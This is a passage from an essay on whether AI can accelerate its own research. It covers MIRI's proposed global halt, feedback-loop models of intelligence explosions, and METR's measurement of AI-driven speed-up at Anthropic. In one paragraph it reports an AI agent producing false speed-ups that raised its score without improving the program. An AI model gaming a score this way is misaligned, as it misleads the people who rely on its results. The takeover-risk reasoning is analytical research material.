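MIRI's draft agreement reverses Yudkowsky's early opposition to regulating AI, and would defeat his 1999 idea of moving abroad to escape the rules. He had objected that bans push research into worse hands and spread to other technologies. The draft addresses the first objection by covering the whole world and the second by exempting narrow AI. It also relies on the size of modern data centres, which he hadn't foreseen. Researchers have used freely available satellite images to track the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates, according to an essay in *Persuasion*. The essay warns that monitoring could become impossible within a few years if better methods made such sites unnecessary.

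Yudkowsky also changed his mind about whether delay is worth the deaths that would occur in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly two billion, a quarter of everyone alive, would die during a thirty-year halt. Suppose a good superintelligence could have saved them, a bad one would kill everyone, and only people now alive count. The halt would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than a third, for example from 3% to over 4%, because only three quarters of those people would be left to save. In the 1990s Yudkowsky thought waiting couldn't raise that chance at all. He now thinks it is close to zero without a halt, so even a small improvement would be enough. For someone who puts the risk of takeover at 10%, as MacAskill might, the chance of a good outcome is already 90%, and even a guaranteed good outcome after the halt would not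 make up for the deaths during it. MacAskill could favour so long a halt only if he also counted future generations or expected it to prevent other disasters.

MIRI has dropped the movement's vocabulary as well as its policy. The word "singularity" does not appear in MIRI's 2020 strategy post, its summary of the agreement, or the discussion of takeoff in the book's supplement. MIRI's staff instead write about "superintelligence", and sometimes about an "intelligence explosion" as one way superintelligence might arrive.

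MIRI no longer fits Yudkowsky's activist definition of a singularitarian either, since it works to prevent superhuman AI for the foreseeable future. But it hasn't permanently given up the goal, since its summary says that a halt should allow time for research into how to design superhuman minds safely. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that monitoring can't last for ever, and suggest that making humans smarter could help with alignment. Vinge included better human brains among his four routes to the singularity, and someone working on them would still have met Yudkowsky's activist definition.

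## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Good's argument and Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment both depend on how much AI systems can help build better ones. For decades nobody could measure this, because no AI system could do useful research. AI models now write most of the code at some AI companies, so part of this feedback can be measured. The evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research considerably in at least one leading company, but it is much less clear that the acceleration could sustain itself.

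### Three feedback loops

In Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the feedback that Good described becomes three separate loops:

- **Software**: AI improves training algorithms, training data and ways of getting more out of a finished model.
- **Chip technology**: AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them.
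- **Chip production**: robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them.

The feedback loops run at very different speeds. A leading model takes about three months to train, though developers can improve a finished model faster. Factories can start producing a new chip design within weeks, but would need about a year to produce as many chips as already exist. A new factory takes years to build.

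Davidson and his colleagues expect AI to take over software research first. The work happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can use their own staff's work as training data. Chip researchers pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, so there is less for a model to learn from, and robots have improved more slowly than other kinds of AI. The loops would therefore probably start one after another, which gives three possible explosions:

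| Explosion | Loops it needs | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | about 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | about 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full-stack | All three | about 90% | 10²³-fold |

(The last column is in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. The chances assume that AI has already taken over the work, and that regulation or war doesn't get in the way.)

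These numbers are very rough, as Davidson and his colleagues admit. They estimate that the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each came from a thousandfold rise in effective compute. A software explosion that reached its limit would equal about four more jumps of that size.

The estimate is as high as 90% for a simple reason. If robots can build everything that robots and chip factories need, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build. That alone gives exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots makes it faster than exponential. Scarce minerals could prevent this, though people have usually found ways around shortages in the past. The 90% doesn't cover when robots will be able to do all that work, which is a harder question.

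A full-stack explosion might start no faster than AI progress in the early 2020s and become extreme only after years of factory building. Vinge, by contrast, imagined a hard takeoff in less than 100 hours. Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff of minutes, hours or days very unlikely even for software, because computing power is limited and new models take months to train.

### How quickly software research gets harder

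Most of the argument is about the software loop, since it could start soonest and needs no new factories. Whether it would speed up or slow down depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses *r* in an idealized model. AI does all the research and the stock of chips never changes. Software that is twice as efficient then provides twice as much research labour from the same chips. The speed of each doubling follows in four steps:

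1. To double software efficiency once, the total research done so far must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.
3. The AI workforce gets through research twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 1.2, the second takes about 5.3 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.7, the second takes about 8.1 months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. (In the growth equation used for Good's argument, *p* = 2 − 1/*r*, so *r* is above 1 exactly when *p* is.)

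| *r* | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | about 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3 years and 2 months |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 15 months |

The first and last rows use the ends of a range that Davidson and Tom Houlden published in 2025. They estimated that *r* is 1.2 but could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. Their evidence is therefore consistent with both a thousandfold gain in 15 months and one that takes longer than recorded history. Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of AI run from 0.8 to 3.5. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models that all include values above and below 1.

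The ranges are so wide because nobody has good data on the inputs to AI research or its outputs. If both grow at steady rates, *r* is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve run from threefold to tenfold a year, depending partly on how much of the training process they cover. If research input triples every year, which is close to recent growth in both staff and chips, *r* is 1 at the low estimate and about 2.1 at the high one.

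A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* on LessWrong objected to this style of forecasting more generally. He pointed out that half the inputs to one of the estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and feared that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. His objection seems right about the forecasts, but the model is still useful because it identifies the number people need to measure.

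It also shows that the speed of progress depends on more than *r*. When AI first takes over research, there may be a large one-off jump in speed. If the first doubling took 18 days instead of six months, then even with *r* at 0.7, ten doublings would take under three years instead of 27. Someone confident that *r* is below 1 could therefore still expect several years of very rapid change.

### Whether experiments would hold the research back

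The idealized model's weakness is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think, and in a software explosion the number of chips is fixed. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 on experiments and other training that never reached a public product, and 10% on final training runs. If a company had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might be waiting to run experiments.

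Even a partial shortage could stop the acceleration. Suppose *r* is 1.2 when researchers and chips increase together. Each doubling of efficiency then needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last. If twice as many researchers sharing the same chips get only 1.41 times as much done, each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before. (Davidson and Houlden intended their own 1.2 to measure the return to thinking alone, so this correction shouldn't apply to it twice.)

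The usual reply is that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If an algorithm needs half as much computing power to reach a given result, they can run twice as many experiments of that kind. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments. This works well if results from small experiments carry over to large models. But some evidence indicates that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year at large scale and only 1.5 times at small scale, which suggests that part of the past progress came from having more and more chips.

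Two economists, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to answer this question by studying how AI companies adjusted their mix of staff and chips as relative prices changed, but their results were inconclusive. An AI company could quite easily run a more direct test by giving similar research teams very different amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover.

### Tests of AI at research work

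In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a randomized trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) reports that the programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the result is still a reason to distrust surveys that rely on people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

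METR is best known for its *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert takes, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. This lets it put very weak and very strong models on the same graph. Tasks in the original study ranged from a few seconds to about eight hours. A revised version in January 2026 had more long tasks, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about it, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

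The measure has two problems as evidence about AI research. First, a 50% success rate is a low standard. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model at 50%, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Second, METR no longer has hard enough tasks. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that its tasks couldn't give reliable values above that. The newest models are stronger still, so the time horizon can no longer show whether progress is speeding up.

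Some researchers have instead asked AI agents to do a whole research project. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, a $3,000 budget and the central question of an unpublished AI paper. The original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission. It scored 2 out of 6 on one project and 1 out of 6 on another.

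The agents were good at tasks that someone could specify in advance. They read the literature, set up the machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they were bad at choosing which idea deserved a week of computing and at abandoning one that had failed. Their own automated reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders, and the agents largely failed to fix the problems. One agent stopped seven hours early. Two projects are a tiny sample, and the graders had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsh. Still, the weakness matters because a fully automated research department would need to choose what to work on.

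AI agents have done better on narrow problems with a clear score. The start-up Weco had one agent spend eight days rewriting another agent's code. The result beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The agent also produced some false speed-ups, which raised the score without improving the program. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (虎嗅网, 2026), a survey on the same site, counts seven successive improvements, some of which carried over to new tasks. But nobody has shown that the improved agent was better at making the next improvement, as recursive self-improvement would require.

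Wen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the whole field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. AI systems can retain useful changes they make to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at making more, but no published study shows self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### What the companies say about themselves

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its own products and systems in May 2026. This figure is less informative than it sounds, because programmers used tools that generated large amounts of code before AI could write it, and the share of code that a model writes doesn't show who decided what the code should do. At Google, AI wrote more than 75% of production code, but 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that only 11.9% of proposed changes went through with very little human involvement.

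In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends on what they counted as leading. Anthropic also said at the time that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Both findings can be true because Claude could lead a quarter of the work while people still did the slowest parts.

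OpenAI announced in the same month that it had met its target of building an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Its next target is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also scores its models on self-improvement, using tasks such as finding faults in research systems and running machine-learning experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or how it weights them, so the percentages don't show how close a model is to any particular goal.

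There are early signs of the chip-technology loop as well. OpenAI said that AI had improved some of its chip designs by up to about 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. Engineers still lead this work, and a factory has to make each improved chip before anyone can use it.

Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's case. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that no company regularly reports how much of its research AI does or how many of its improvements came from AI's ideas.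 They also found no publicly known system that sets its own research agenda.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best measurement so far comes from a study METR published on 5 November 2026. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic staff.

They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains the method, which estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, you fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then compare the slopes.

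According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on its tests in the past year as in the previous two.

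METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If so, without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of 1.9 times.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but the figure could still be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and didn't affect the rest, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast. Thorstad described this kind of bottleneck.

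METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up in well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reasons for caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate would have been 20% higher, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But progress could speed up again as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

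The more serious problem is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that explaining what caused the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. The worry is reasonable, but the removal means everyone else has to trust METR's judgment, and METR's own researchers disagreed about how to read the data.

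Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of the study. He points out that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic, which commissioned the study, was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position benefits from looking unstoppable. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also criticized Anthropic's public risk report from August for understating the acceleration, which is hard to explain if the aim was to flatter the company.

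METR's figure is higher than earlier ones mainly because it includes unreleased models, which also helps explain why others had seen nothing unusual. In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in the essay "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have agreed. He may still be right about real research, because a model can improve quickly on hundreds of tests without getting much better at choosing a research question.

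### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

AI could double the speed of research without leading to an explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress would keep speeding up if people stopped adding researchers and chips. They call such continued speeding up *self-sustaining acceleration*. It is a weaker condition than an explosion in their strict sense, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time.

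Their basic model has three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

- *a* is the change in the rate of new discoveries when algorithms become 1% more efficient. It is well below 1 in most industries, because ideas get harder to find.
- *b* is the change in AI capabilities when algorithms become 1% more efficient.
- *c* is the change in the rate of new discoveries when AI capabilities rise by 1%.

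Acceleration sustains itself if *a* + *bc* is greater than 1. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.5, *c* has to be above 1.2, so a 1% gain in capabilities must increase the rate of discovery by more than 1.2%. If any step between capabilities and discovery weakens, for example because experiments run short of chips, *c* falls and the condition may no longer hold.

Cunningham and his colleagues applied this condition to real data by expressing it in points on the Epoch index. To meet it, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using AI engineers' reports of how much the tools helped them, they estimated that each point had raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the four times needed to meet the condition.

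By this rough calculation, the loop was not yet strong enough in September 2026. The calculation relies on the kind of self-reports that misled people in METR's trial, so if engineers overestimate the help they get, the true figure is below 9%. But Cunningham and his colleagues also thought the figure had been rising recently, and they published before METR's study of Anthropic came out.

The two results don't contradict each other. Anthropic's chip supply kept growing while its progress doubled in speed, so the study can't show what would have happened with a fixed supply. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a "reproduction number", which plays the same role as *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile. This number could rise above 1 before anyone notices progress accelerating, and progress could be very fast with the number below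 1.

Cunningham and his colleagues describe another way to be fooled, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress would look very fast for a while and then stop until somebody improved the other process. Some of the easiest things to improve also have low limits. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, optimizing it can at most double that share.

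A feedback loop could also be powerful but narrow, which is an example of Chalmers's correlation obstacles. AI might become superhuman at making algorithms more efficient, because a computer can check the result immediately, without getting much better at running a hospital or winning a lawsuit. Research on algorithms could then accelerate for years with little effect on the economy. The uneven abilities of current models make this more plausible than it would have seemed to Good or Yudkowsky, though skill at programming and mathematics is useful in many jobs.

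### What people in the field expect

The heads of AI companies now say that recursive self-improvement has begun. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", dated 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. He wanted companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". These men know more than outsiders about what their models can do, but they are also raising enormous sums of money based on those capabilities.

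Later in September, more than twenty researchers published a paper on the subject. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to some tentative extrapolations in the paper, by the middle of 2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. Pachocki has also said publicly that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling up at full speed.

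METR's study led many people to expect faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a naive extrapolation put fully automated AI research less than a year away. He wasn't surprised by the result, but others were. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

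Mowshowitz also thought events were several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. In that scenario, AI speeds up research more and more until it produces superintelligence by the end of 2027. The comparison may understate how far ahead of the scenario Anthropic is, because the scenario's speed-ups refer to algorithms alone, while METR measured overall progress, part of which comes from additional chips. If chips contributed as much as before, algorithms must have been improving about three times as fast to make total progress twice as fast. But the scenario requires the acceleration to continue through every later stage, and one year of data is weak evidence that it will.

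Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, accepts that AI companies will soon have hundreds of thousands of automated workers, but doubts that there will be one recognizable moment when AI research becomes automated. The result might be faster progress of the familiar kind or a fundamental change in what AI is. This seems to describe 2026 better than either a sudden explosion or no acceleration, though a gradual start doesn't rule out a sudden acceleration later.

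AI researchers in general are divided over an argument much like Good's, that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. AI Impacts has asked them about it several times. In the 2016 survey, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The 2023 answers were similar. Nearly all respondents answered before AI could do much of their own work, so a new survey might get quite different answers.
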